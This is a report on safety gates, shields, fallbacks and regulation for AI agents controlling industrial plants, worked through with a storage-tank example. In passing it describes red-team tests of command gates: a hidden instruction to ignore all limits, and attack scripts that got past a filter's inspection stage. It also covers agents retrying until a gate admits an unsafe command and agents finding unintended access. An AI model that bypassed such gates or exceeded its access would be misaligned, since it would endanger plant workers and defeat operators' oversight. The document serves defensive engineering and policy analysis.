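The researchers compute the shield before training starts, by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses the valve position and the other chooses the tank's worst possible behaviour. The shield forbids any move from which the second player could force an overflow or an empty tank. It therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres, enough to bring a tank holding 94 litres to its 100-litre limit. Like the switching rule in Simplex, the calculation is based on what could happen next.

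The guarantee holds only if the description of the tank covers everything the tank can do. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 could add 9 litres and cause an overflow. The shield must also stay in place after training, because a system that has always had its unsafe choices corrected may never have learned to avoid them.

### A filter for the tank

Simplex switches between two controllers, but a plant can instead trim the agent's command by just enough to keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that do this with a control barrier function, a formula for the remaining safety margin. If h is the margin, the filter requires

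dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The rule lets the margin shrink by at most a fraction α of what remains per unit of time. As the margin approaches zero, the speed at which it may shrink does too, so the process never crosses the limit.

For the storage tank, let h = 9 − level, the distance to the trip in metres. With a floor area of 50 square metres, a net inflow of Q cubic metres a minute reduces the margin by Q ÷ 50 metres a minute. The rule then becomes Q ≤ 50αh. With α = 0.1 per minute, this is

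Q ≤ 5 × (9 − level)

| Level (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted net inflow (m³ a minute) | What the agent gets if it asks for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 8 metres, the filter cuts a request for 15 to 5 and passes a request for 3 unchanged. It allows 15 only at or below 6 metres. If the agent always takes the maximum, the margin after t minutes is its starting value times e^(−0.1t). The level would be 8.63 metres ten minutes after passing 8 metres, and 8.95 metres after half an hour.

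When the tank has room, the filter also lets the agent fill it faster than a flat limit of 5 would, taking 11 minutes instead of 20 to go from 6 to 8 metres. But the filter relies on the valve responding to commands. If the valve sticks while the inflow is 15, the operator has only 3 minutes 20 seconds between the alarm and the trip, compared with at least ten minutes under the flat limit. A plant that counts the operator as a layer of protection should apply whichever limit is lower.

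Engineers must also choose α. At 0.3 per minute, the filter would permit 15 cubic metres a minute at 8 metres, which leaves little margin if a valve is slow. A smaller α is safer but slows more deliveries.

The same approach works for electricity. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) simulates a market in which households trade power over a local grid. Before the trades take effect, a program calculates the voltage at every point and the load on every line. If any voltage would fall outside 95% to 105% of its normal value, or any line would overheat, the program reduces all the power fed into the grid by the same proportion, and only as much as needed.

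### What a false reading does

The filter's only measure of the level is a sensor reading. If the sensor reads one metre low, the filter allows 10 cubic metres a minute at a true level of 8 metres. It then slows the flow as the reading approaches 9 metres, when the true level is approaching the rim of the tank at 10 metres. If the sensor sticks at 6 metres when the tank is at that level, the filter keeps allowing 15 cubic metres a minute, and the tank overflows 13 minutes 20 seconds later.

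A trip with its own sensor would still stop the filling at 9 metres in both cases. Engineers can also build the sensor's known error into the margin. For a sensor that may read up to 20 centimetres low, they would use h = 8.8 − reading, which allows 4 cubic metres a minute at a reading of 8 metres. This helps with small errors but not with a stuck sensor.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that no gate can get around missing information. Take two states that require different decisions, and let δ measure how well the available readings distinguish them, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

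ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

where ᾱ is the gate's risk of permitting something unsafe and β is how often it may fail to permit something useful. With a stuck sensor, a tank at 6 metres and a tank at 8.9 look identical, so δ is 0. If the plant wants the gate to allow fast filling 90% of the time at 6 metres, the gate will also allow it at least 90% of the time at 8.9. A cleverer algorithm can't improve on this, but a second sensor can.

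The filter also needs a rule for what to do when it detects bad data. The F-16's collision-avoidance system must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a navigation fault might otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and fly it into the ground. That rule suits an aircraft with a pilot at the controls. On the tank, a filter that switched itself off would leave the agent with no limit, so it should close the inlet valve instead.

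Researchers have rarely tested this weakness. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* reviews earlier work on AI agents in power systems, including several safety gates, and finds no study that corrupted the data that both the agent and its gate relied on.

### Trying until something passes

AI agents routinely retry when a command fails, so an agent can get an unsafe command through a gate without intending any harm. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that checks each proposal separately and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of k unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50.

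The remedy is to work out the whole set of safe actions without considering what the agent has proposed. The tank's filter does this. At 8 metres it permits any net inflow up to 5 cubic metres a minute, and that limit stays the same however often the agent requests 15. Wan and colleagues show that safety then doesn't depend on the agent, provided that the agent has no other route to the equipment and the fallback is sound.

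Small risks still add up over time. If the gate made one check a minute, and each check had a one-in-a-million chance of permitting an unsafe action, the risks over a year would add up to about 53% (525,600 ÷ 1,000,000). A fixed calculation like the tank's adds no random error, so the remaining risk lies in the sensors, the model of the tank and the fallback.

### Rate limits and segmentation

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can change something. Suppose the tank's net inflow starts at 2.5 cubic metres a minute and the agent can raise it by at most 0.5 each minute. From a level of 6 metres, the liquid would reach the alarm after about 15 minutes 40 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 40 seconds if the agent could raise the inflow to 15 immediately. But by then the inflow would have passed 10, and the operator would have less than five minutes before the trip. A rate limit gives more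 time to notice a problem but can't replace a limit on the flow itself. The rate limit should apply only to opening the valve, because slowing the closure would make an overflow more likely.

Segmentation divides a site so that one fault or intruder can't reach all of it. A plant with 50 tanks could split them into five groups of ten, each with its own agent account and gateway. A stolen password would then expose only ten tanks. However, segmentation doesn't stop copies of one AI model from making the same mistake in every group.

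### Going back to conventional control

Guidance from CISA and its partners calls for plants to be able to switch every process that uses AI back to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI system's performance falls below a safe level, and their emergency procedures should include the steps for bypassing or replacing the system.

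On the tank, the old level controller could take over if the agent sent no signal for 30 seconds, or if the filter cut the agent's requests three times in an hour. The old controller should keep track of the valve's position while the agent is in charge, so the valve doesn't jump at handover. The plant should also use the old controller regularly, since a fault in unused equipment can go unnoticed for years. Manual control is a weaker fallback because it depends on the operator's skill and available time.

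Falling back to conventional control may reduce performance only slightly where that control already works well. Neubauer and colleagues found that conventional methods remain more widely used than language models for fast control loops in buildings. They see language models mainly as a way to interpret information around those controllers.

The agencies recommend that plants prepare for a rollback by recording a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup. Restoring a backup works well for alarm settings and programs, but restoring an old valve position can be dangerous. Suppose the agent set the net inflow to 15 cubic metres a minute when the level was 5 metres, which the filter permits. If someone restores that valve position when the level is 8.5 metres, the liquid will reach the trip in 1 minute 40 seconds. Restored commands should therefore pass through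 the same filter as new ones.

### Stop buttons

A button that stops the agent's software may not stop what the agent has started. If the agent has turned on the second pump, the pump will keep running after the software closes. A plant therefore needs separate controls to cut the agent's access, hand the process to another controller, and put the equipment in a safe state. On the tank, one button could do the first two, and another could set off the trip.

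Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't simply stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers that steer an aircraft into a safe circling path or move a spacecraft to a safe orbit.

An electricity grid can't stop either. Suppose an agent controls batteries that supply 500 megawatts during the evening peak. Switching them all off would be like losing a large power station, and could cause automatic relays to disconnect customers. A safer stop control would remove the agent but let each battery's own controller hold its output and respond to the grid's frequency until operators arranged a replacement.

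Cooling systems have the same problem. If the tank supplied another unit with 3 cubic metres of cooling water a minute, closing the inlet when the level reached 6 metres would leave enough water for 100 minutes, after which the other unit would overheat. So the tank would need a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the operator would have to restore the inflow before the water ran out.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of common safety software for language models, which blocks outputs it classifies as dangerous but offers no alternative. A car heading for an obstacle will crash if the software merely refuses to steer. In one of the paper's simulations, a monitor that responded to danger by stopping had the lowest crash rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash.

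### Tests with AI controllers

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to detect danger and steer away from it. In a simulation of a vehicle driving past obstacles, they compared it with larger models that they had only prompted to act as safety filters.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the simulator's exact data | 85.2% | 13.2% |
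| Small trained model | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on consequences clearly helped, though the larger models are no longer current. Monitors that judged only the next step did worse, because they often reacted too late for recovery. But the filter still failed in nearly a fifth of runs, far too often to replace the tank's trip. It also tended to overestimate its ability to recover. The method needs a simulator that accurately reports when something has gone wrong, which many plants don't have.

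In another test, the filter advised a simulated human driver, and its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver heeded only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. A filter placed between the controller and the equipment doesn't depend on anyone following its advice.

Fixed rules have done better on narrower tasks. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, with a programmed gate that checks commands against fixed rules before they reach the motor controls. The developers wrote 50 scenarios covering eight kinds of dangerous command, including positions out of range, invalid speeds and a hidden instruction to ignore all limits. They ran each scenario with four leading language models, and no dangerous command passed the gate in any of the 200 runs. Because the gate applies the same rules whichever model sends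 the command, the 200 runs are closer to 50 tests than to 200. The motors were simulated, so the runs couldn't reveal equipment faults.

Attackers may still find gaps in a programmed gate. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a test of the filter from *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. The filter's developers attacked it with 1,932 scripts and found ways around the stage that inspects a program before it runs. The filter wrongly rejected none of 631 legitimate scripts, which matters because people tend to switch off protections that interrupt their work. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's prediction that a single false recovery by the F-16's system would lead pilots to turn it off.

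A test can't show whether a gate's model of the plant is right if it uses the same model to decide which commands are unsafe. *TwinGridShield* (2026) checks agents' commands in 1,000 trials on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, but it uses the same simplified power model to run the gate and to judge the gate's decisions. That model leaves out voltage, so the gate could allow a command that caused a dangerous voltage, and the test could still count the command as safe. A fairer test would judge the gate with a more detailed model or on real equipment.

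### When nobody can define the safe region

All these methods need a boundary between safe and unsafe states. The tank has one important variable, so engineers can write its boundary in a line. For a process with 20 variables, dividing each into just ten ranges would give them 10²⁰ combinations to classify. Hobbs and colleagues describe how to avoid this by simulating the backup controller from the current state and checking that it brings the plant to a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe. But the further ahead the simulation runs, the more any error in the model or the readings affects the result.

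Other harms have no measurable boundary. The agent in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* runs a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers. The machine's safety software limits what the agent can do to the equipment but has no model of the coating process, so it can't detect a ruined mirror. Some rules, such as the limit on how fast the power may rise, are project policy that the machine doesn't enforce.

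*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) finds a similar limit in cloud computing. A shield can enforce a precise constraint on a machine's state, but whether a change to a company's servers makes sense depends on what the change is for. The paper's method has several AI models judge the change, which gives only probabilistic assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn that guarding an unreliable component works only when the safety requirements are well defined, because otherwise the guard can't detect errors.

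Even the tank has decisions of this kind, because no margin h represents whether a technician should bypass the trip this afternoon.

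## What do regulators and security agencies require?

Plants normally follow written procedures to decide whether to do something like bypass the tank's trip, and the law often requires such procedures. In the United States, for example, a plant that holds large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must assess changes to its equipment, technology or operating procedures before making them. That duty would normally cover raising the tank's alarm from 8 metres to 8.9, whether a person or an agent proposed it.

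Few binding rules deal specifically with AI agents. Most of what governments have published about agents in plants is advice. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, but an insurer or a court might later ask why.

### Advice on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). CISA and its partners state that the guidance is voluntary.

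The agencies' main recommendation for agents is to limit AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop, both for safety and because of the delays that AI can add to a control process. They don't forbid such control or specify how much is too much. Where AI changes control logic, they want plants to have a person step in when the process crosses a safety threshold, a different sensor gives a certain reading or the process changes state. For example, an agent at the tank might adjust the valve freely until the level reaches 7.5 metres, then need the operator's approval to continue. The agencies also want a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

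They are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models are unreliable and sometimes produce made-up information. Their definition of AI covers some conventional protection systems with fixed logic, but the guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and agents. It therefore does not call for human approval of the tank's trip.

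The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property around the process. A company that follows this principle can't blame its agent for a spill. But the principle doesn't settle which human is responsible, and the operator on shift is easy to blame. The agencies recommend that the plant, the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any contractor agree on their roles beforehand, partly to avoid confusion over liability.

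Suppliers already build AI into industrial devices, so a plant could acquire an AI controller without deciding to use one. The agencies suggest that buyers ask where a product contains AI, whether it works without a constant connection to the supplier, and under what conditions the operator can turn the AI features off. They also want owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job, as the old level controller might at the tank.

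### Advice on agents in offices and data centres

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five of the same partners published stricter advice on agents. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advised organisations to consider, where possible, simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

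Taken literally, the advice to use agents for "low-risk tasks only" would rule out an agent whose mistake could cause a spill. But the agencies wrote that guidance for IT environments, and they refer readers to the December 2025 document for the governance of AI in operational technology (OT). That document advises plant owners to "limit active control", and neither document explains how the two pieces of advice fit together. The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly support mission-critical functions in critical infrastructure and defence, so operators already seem to be using them for more than low-risk tasks.

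The guidance recommends several overlapping security controls, with separate agents for separate functions. It advises organisations to increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it after failures. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well.

Agreement among several agents may add less protection than it seems to, because AI models share many of their errors. In uncertain situations, the agencies want an agent to stop and refer the problem to a person by default. That default needs adapting for a plant, because some processes, such as cooling, can't safely stop.

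### Four categories of nuclear AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, sort AI by how independently it acts and how much its failure would matter. Their 2024 paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and each regulator may still reach its own verdict on a particular system. The two questions produce four categories, which the regulators call regions. At the tank, they might look like this:

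| Region | AI's autonomy | Significance of a failure | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low | Drafts a weekly summary of deliveries |
| Two | High | Low | Sets the heating in the control room |
| Three | Low | High | Proposes new trip settings for an engineer to check |
| Four | High | High | Decides when to bypass the trip |

Regions three and four differ mainly in whether there is time to check the AI's output. In region three, people can check it before anyone acts on it, but the check has to be thorough because a hidden error could be serious. In region four, a check may be technically possible but take too long, as in the regulators' example of AI that optimises control and protection.

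A plant can justify a region-four system either by showing that the AI will work properly or by relying on more robust equipment to deal with the AI's failures. Showing that the AI will work properly is very difficult. The regulators wrote that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance, and that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. An engineer would therefore have no failure probability to enter for the AI in a layer of protection analysis.

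The second way is more promising because the safety case can rest on conventional equipment that limits what the AI can do. An agent that moves the inlet valve would belong in region four if nothing else prevented an overflow, but an independent trip and a containment wall make its failure much less significant. If the agent can bypass the trip, the safety case can't rely on that trip. Where the consequences are severe and conventional systems can't prevent them, the regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify, though they accept that better methods of analysis may appear.

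Systems in the lower regions can still affect safety indirectly. In one of the regulators' examples, AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which causes more reactor trips and puts unnecessary demands on the protection system. AI can also reduce risk. If it handles hazardous material inside a sealed glove box, the lower radiation dose to workers may outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

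### Gaps in the American nuclear rules

The NRC has so far decided that it does not need separate rules for AI. It began reviewing its existing rules in June 2023, and the Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute worked from the NRC's regulatory guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. These guides describe acceptable ways to comply, and companies may propose others.

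The review covered more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71 of them, or roughly one in seven. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight kinds of gap. One is "implied manual actions", meaning guidance that relies on a person doing something without saying so. For instance, an instruction to inspect a pump before restarting it may rely on the inspector noticing an unlisted problem, such as an odd smell or a leaking seal. Another kind concerns habitability, since rules that keep a control room fit for people make less sense if a plant runs with nobody in it. Others involve software for critical applications and test programmes that may leave out AI.

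Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, describes how an internal working group compared nine regulatory options for AI. The group preferred various forms of guidance, including a general regulatory guide for AI. Its four least preferred options were new rulemaking, doing nothing, revising existing guides one by one and relying on industry standards for AI. However, guidance takes time to write, and Dennis acknowledges that without it applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

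The NRC's position has changed little since. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* quoted Dennis calling the current regulations "fairly flexible". On a web page last reviewed in November 2026, the NRC describes its framework as generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clarification. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that a presidential order of September 2026 introduced the term, which refers to the same technologies.

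Adaptive AI, which keeps learning after installation, fits this approach badly because the regulator reviews a design at one point in time. The three regulators warned in 2024 that earlier evidence of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system changes its behaviour in response to feedback. They recommended continuous monitoring and careful control of retraining. On its November 2026 pages, the NRC announces no separate rule for such systems. A similar problem arises if an agent's developer replaces the underlying model every few months, even if the agent learns nothing while in use.

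### Part 53

The NRC's newest binding rules on operators are in Part 53, a licensing framework for commercial reactors of any type. It took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Plants licensed under the older rules keep their existing requirements, including the rule that only licensed people may operate the controls.

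Part 53 creates a class of plant called a self-reliant mitigation facility. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says such a plant does not rely on humans for its core safety functions. The designer must show that, without any human action, the plant would stay within radiation limits during an accident and reach a defined end state.

Such a plant may use "generally licensed reactor operators". The rule itself licenses them once they hold the job and have passed the plant's approved training and examination programme, so they don't apply to the NRC individually. The plant reports their names once a year, and the NRC can suspend an operator's licence for violations.

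This rule relaxes the requirements for people at plants that can stay safe without them. It does not let an AI agent take over a safety task that a plant would otherwise give to a person. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained that the key question is whether safe operation relies on the operator, not how autonomous the plant is. One commenter wanted "digital software/controls" added to the features that help a plant qualify. The NRC refused because the rule is meant to ensure highly robust protection against human error, such as inherent design features.

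In another reply, however, the NRC let applicants meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method, so software is not excluded. A simple automatic shutdown system could presumably help meet them, but a designer who relied on a language-model agent would face the same lack of evidence that makes region four difficult.

Operators at every plant must also be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are working. The proposed rule required this only at self-reliant plants, but the NRC extended it after a commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also work off-site. The question of off-site shutdown is likely to come up more often, since the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists remote and autonomous operations among the new issues the agency expects.

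A licensed operator must also monitor the plant during any action that may affect reactivity. One commenter envisaged an unlicensed person ordering a reactor into preset "states" or "modes". The NRC replied that this might be allowed if the person did not operate the controls and a licensed operator was monitoring. It did not discuss AI agents giving such orders, but an agent would probably have to meet at least these two conditions. The licensed operator would then be a human on the loop, with the right to shut down the reactor.

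Applicants must also analyse which functions the plant needs and divide them between people and machines. The NRC used to cover this analysis in guidance but moved it into the binding rule because new designs use automation in new ways.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't give away all of its control over operators. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing them, and the NRC cited this duty when it rejected a proposal to let companies certify their own operators. The Act also defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls, so licensing an AI agent as one would probably take a new law from Congress.

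### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit legally binding requirements for human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

It is unclear which agents this covers. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. AI that monitors a waterworks' tank for overfilling would probably count. An agent that runs the pumps might not, even though it could do more damage. But the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which favours including the agent. A tank at a chemical works is not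 on the infrastructure list, although the Act has separate provisions for AI in certain regulated products.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
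- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk AI systems to suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

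Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough, but it does require that people can oversee the system effectively. When the tank fills at 15 cubic metres a minute, the liquid reaches the trip before the operator can respond to the alarm. A stop button would then be little use, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the oversight was not effective. The provision on automation bias looks weaker, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not eliminate the bias.

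These duties do not apply yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Aviation, grids and standards

Aviation regulators are developing rules for AI in stages. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning, and starts with the first kind. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They mainly cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more independent systems for later.

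The binding standards for system operators on the North American grid cover control room staff and set no specific limits on AI agents. Under a new requirement, New York utilities will report to regulators what AI they use, but the requirement does not restrict that use.

Standards bodies could fill some of these gaps, because regulators often accept compliance with a standard as evidence of safety. So far they have produced little that would help. CISA and its partners note that international AI standards mostly suit IT, and Dennis reports that existing standards do not readily address the gaps in the nuclear guides. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the main international document on AI in safety functions, is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements.

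### The texts side by side

| Text | Who must comply | Where a person is needed | Main technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | US reactors licensed under it | Operating the controls, and monitoring actions that may affect reactivity | Immediate shutdown from the operator's location |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Oversight during use, with power to override and stop | A halt in a safe state, automatic logs, protection against errors and attacks |
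| Three nuclear regulators' paper, 2024 | Nobody | Depends on the region | Simple, independent equipment to cover AI failures |
| OT guidance, December 2025 | Nobody | Active control, especially of critical operations | Return to conventional or manual control, safe operating limits, no standing access from outside |
| Agent guidance, May 2026 | Nobody | Actions with high impact or that are hard to reverse | Minimum permissions, overlapping controls, separation of agents |

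Neither of the two binding texts requires a person to approve every command. The advice comes closer to doing so, but companies are free to disregard it.

### Too loose or too strict?

The NRC's replies to comments on Part 53 are the best record of the arguments, covering 915 comments from 152 submissions. Some critics thought the rule was too lenient. A New York State energy agency wanted the new class of operators to have licences and medical checks like those of other reactor operators. The NRC answered that these operators have so little effect on safety that they need less oversight. The agency also worried that states and the public would struggle to follow rules that depend on each plant's own staffing plan. The NRC replied that the approved plans will be public.

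Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor company, asked for one person on each shift with authority over everything at the plant. The NRC called this overly restrictive. The company's concern becomes more serious if remote operators and several agents share a plant, because the Überlingen collision showed the danger of leaving it unclear whose instruction comes first. The NRC intends to examine staff roles when it reviews each plant's human-factors programme.

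Others found the rule too strict. Hybrid Power Technologies complained that it focused too heavily on operators and neglected the automation of future reactors. The NRC replied that the new class of operators was a simplification for highly automated plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted a fixed time limit, such as 72 hours, after which a plant could rely on people and still count as self-reliant. The NRC refused because a plant could meet an arbitrary limit without reaching its defined end state, and might then still need someone to restore its cooling.

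In Europe, the debate is mostly about when the AI Act should apply. The European Commission justified the delay by pointing out that the standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. Civil-society groups objected that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer while companies put more high-risk systems into use.

Both the European law and the security agencies' advice rely on human oversight, but neither sets a minimum performance for it. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A company whose reviewers performed that poorly could still record a human approval for every high-stakes action. The NRC does review staffing and human factors before it licenses a plant. Other regulators could usefully require companies to test reviewers with planted dangerous requests and report how many they catch.

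## Should an agent ever act without a human's approval?

Whether an AI agent should act without a human's approval depends on the action, the limits around it and the evidence supporting it. Automatic trips have acted without approval for decades. A company can record a human approval for every command without making its plant any safer, so the purpose of the approval matters. The strong case against giving agents unconstrained authority supports limiting what they can do more directly than it supports requiring approval for every action.

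### The argument against unconstrained authority

The nuclear regulators, the security agencies and Bloomfield and Rushby each support parts of this argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents sometimes act in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Some actions in a plant are irreversible.
3. Nobody can yet show that agents are as reliable as those actions demand.
4. An agent with broad access can defeat several layers of protection at once.
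5. Limits that don't depend on the agent must therefore remain in place.

The premise that agents can behave in unforeseen ways is the easiest to support, because the deleted database and the breached Medicare portal are both examples. People also do unexpected things, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. But plants limit people too, through trips that operators can't easily cancel and the threat of losing their licences.

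An agent can cause irreversible harm, such as a spill, by acting without approval, but irreversible harm, such as a meltdown, can also happen while a request waits for approval. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to strictly control particular actions, such as bypassing the storage tank's trip, but not to delay closing the inlet valve, which makes the tank safer.

Whether engineers can show that an agent is reliable enough to act without approval depends on the action. They could feasibly show that it fails less than once in 100 deliveries, but not less than once in a million. Better models won't necessarily close this gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, robustness and the ability to recognise likely failure as separate from capability, and warns that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability.

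The owner's setup determines whether an agent has broad access. The fourth premise is false at a plant where the agent can't reach the alarm or the trip, so limiting access is the most useful change. The owner still has to check that the limits hold, because agents have sometimes found access that nobody meant to give them.

The conclusion also assumes that the limits prevent more harm than they cause. This is easy to accept for a trip at 9 metres, but less obvious for a cap on cooling water, which could stop an agent from sending extra water in an emergency. A plant can reduce this risk by letting a qualified person, but not the agent, exceed the cap.

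None of the premises is about human approval. A narrow plate in the inlet pipe is an independent limit that works without anyone's approval. Approval is another kind of independent limit, but Anthropic's experiment showed that it is a weak one when requests are frequent. It matters most for decisions like bypassing the trip, where nobody can write down the limit and a person's judgement may be the only independent check.

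### The case for acting at machine speed

Petr Svoboda, who founded the software platform CodeNOW, argues in TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences* that a company which approves every action recreates the queue that automation was supposed to remove. Svoboda proposes that the company decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take, so humans would still decide, but earlier. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security experts at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 also argued for moving beyond the human in the loop. The article predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands.

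Queueing is a problem even at the tank. Suppose the agent's 200 requests a shift arrive at random, one every 3.6 minutes on average, and the operator spends exactly three minutes on each. The operator can just keep up, but by the standard formula for such queues, a request waits an average of 7.5 minutes before the operator starts reading it. At a net inflow of 5 cubic metres a minute, the liquid rises 75 centimetres in that time, so the operator is reviewing a request based on an outdated level.

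Some dangers also develop too fast for a response to wait in a queue for human approval. The grid's frequency relays and the F-16's collision-avoidance system act without it for this reason, and a cyberattack can be nearly as quick. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) models an industrial network in which an attacker can go from the first scan to tampering with a tank in five steps. At 30 seconds a step, that takes two and a half minutes, while the storage tank's operator needs eight minutes to deal with a single alarm.

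Staffing makes the problem worse, because an operator who spends eight minutes on each alarm can handle only seven an hour, too few if an attacker reaches ten tanks at once. Operators also make mistakes, as they did at Three Mile Island. Where approval has become a formality, it causes delay and adds little protection.

The cost of delay is harder to establish. Svoboda cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs the world's 500 largest companies almost $1.4 trillion a year, but that figure covers stoppages of every kind, so a plant can't use it to work out how much it loses by waiting for approvals.

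Svoboda's own opening example shows the risk of approving whole categories of action. A logistics company lets an agent adjust its scheduling without asking for approval. One adjustment makes the system miscalculate customs tariffs, and nobody notices for eight hours. Whoever approved "scheduling changes" had not thought of tariffs. Approving a category takes more foresight than approving a single action, because the person has to imagine everything the category could include.

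Svoboda would still limit the agents' authority. Every agent has its own identity and narrow permissions that the company can revoke. Its actions are recorded as they happen, and it can be stopped without stopping everything else. A named person or department accepts the risk of each category in advance. This partly addresses the worry about accountability, but it could create a new moral crumple zone if the named person has no real say over the limits.

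The two sides disagree less about limits on agents than about when a person should decide. The case for acting without approval is strongest when the action makes the process safer, such as closing a valve, or when a fault leaves no time to ask. It is much weaker when the only benefit is finishing a delivery early.

### An agent that reboots tank controls

Cyber defence is a hard case because a defensive action can be urgent and still disrupt the plant. Le and Stadler's study is a useful test of this.

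The two researchers, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a software replica of a small industrial network with two operators' screens, an engineering workstation, two controllers and two water tanks. The attacker starts inside the office network and tries to reach the tanks. The defending agent is a narrow model trained by trial and error, with no language model in it.

Every 30 seconds, Le and Stadler's agent receives six counts of data packets: one for traffic between the parts of the network, three for traffic between the supervisory computers and the office, and two for traffic between the controllers and the supervisory network. It gets no data on the level in either tank. It then chooses among seven options: wait, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and gives it new passwords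 and a new network address, which locks the attacker out but can interrupt the process.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 running guesses about how far the attacker has got. The researchers tested it on the replica in 20 runs of about 50 minutes against each of three kinds of attacker. It performed nearly as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did. In simulation it also beat a simple rule that reset whatever looked most suspicious.

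Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real defender would not have. The researchers also recorded only 40,000 periods over 14 days, while a full model of the traffic would have needed about 100 million.

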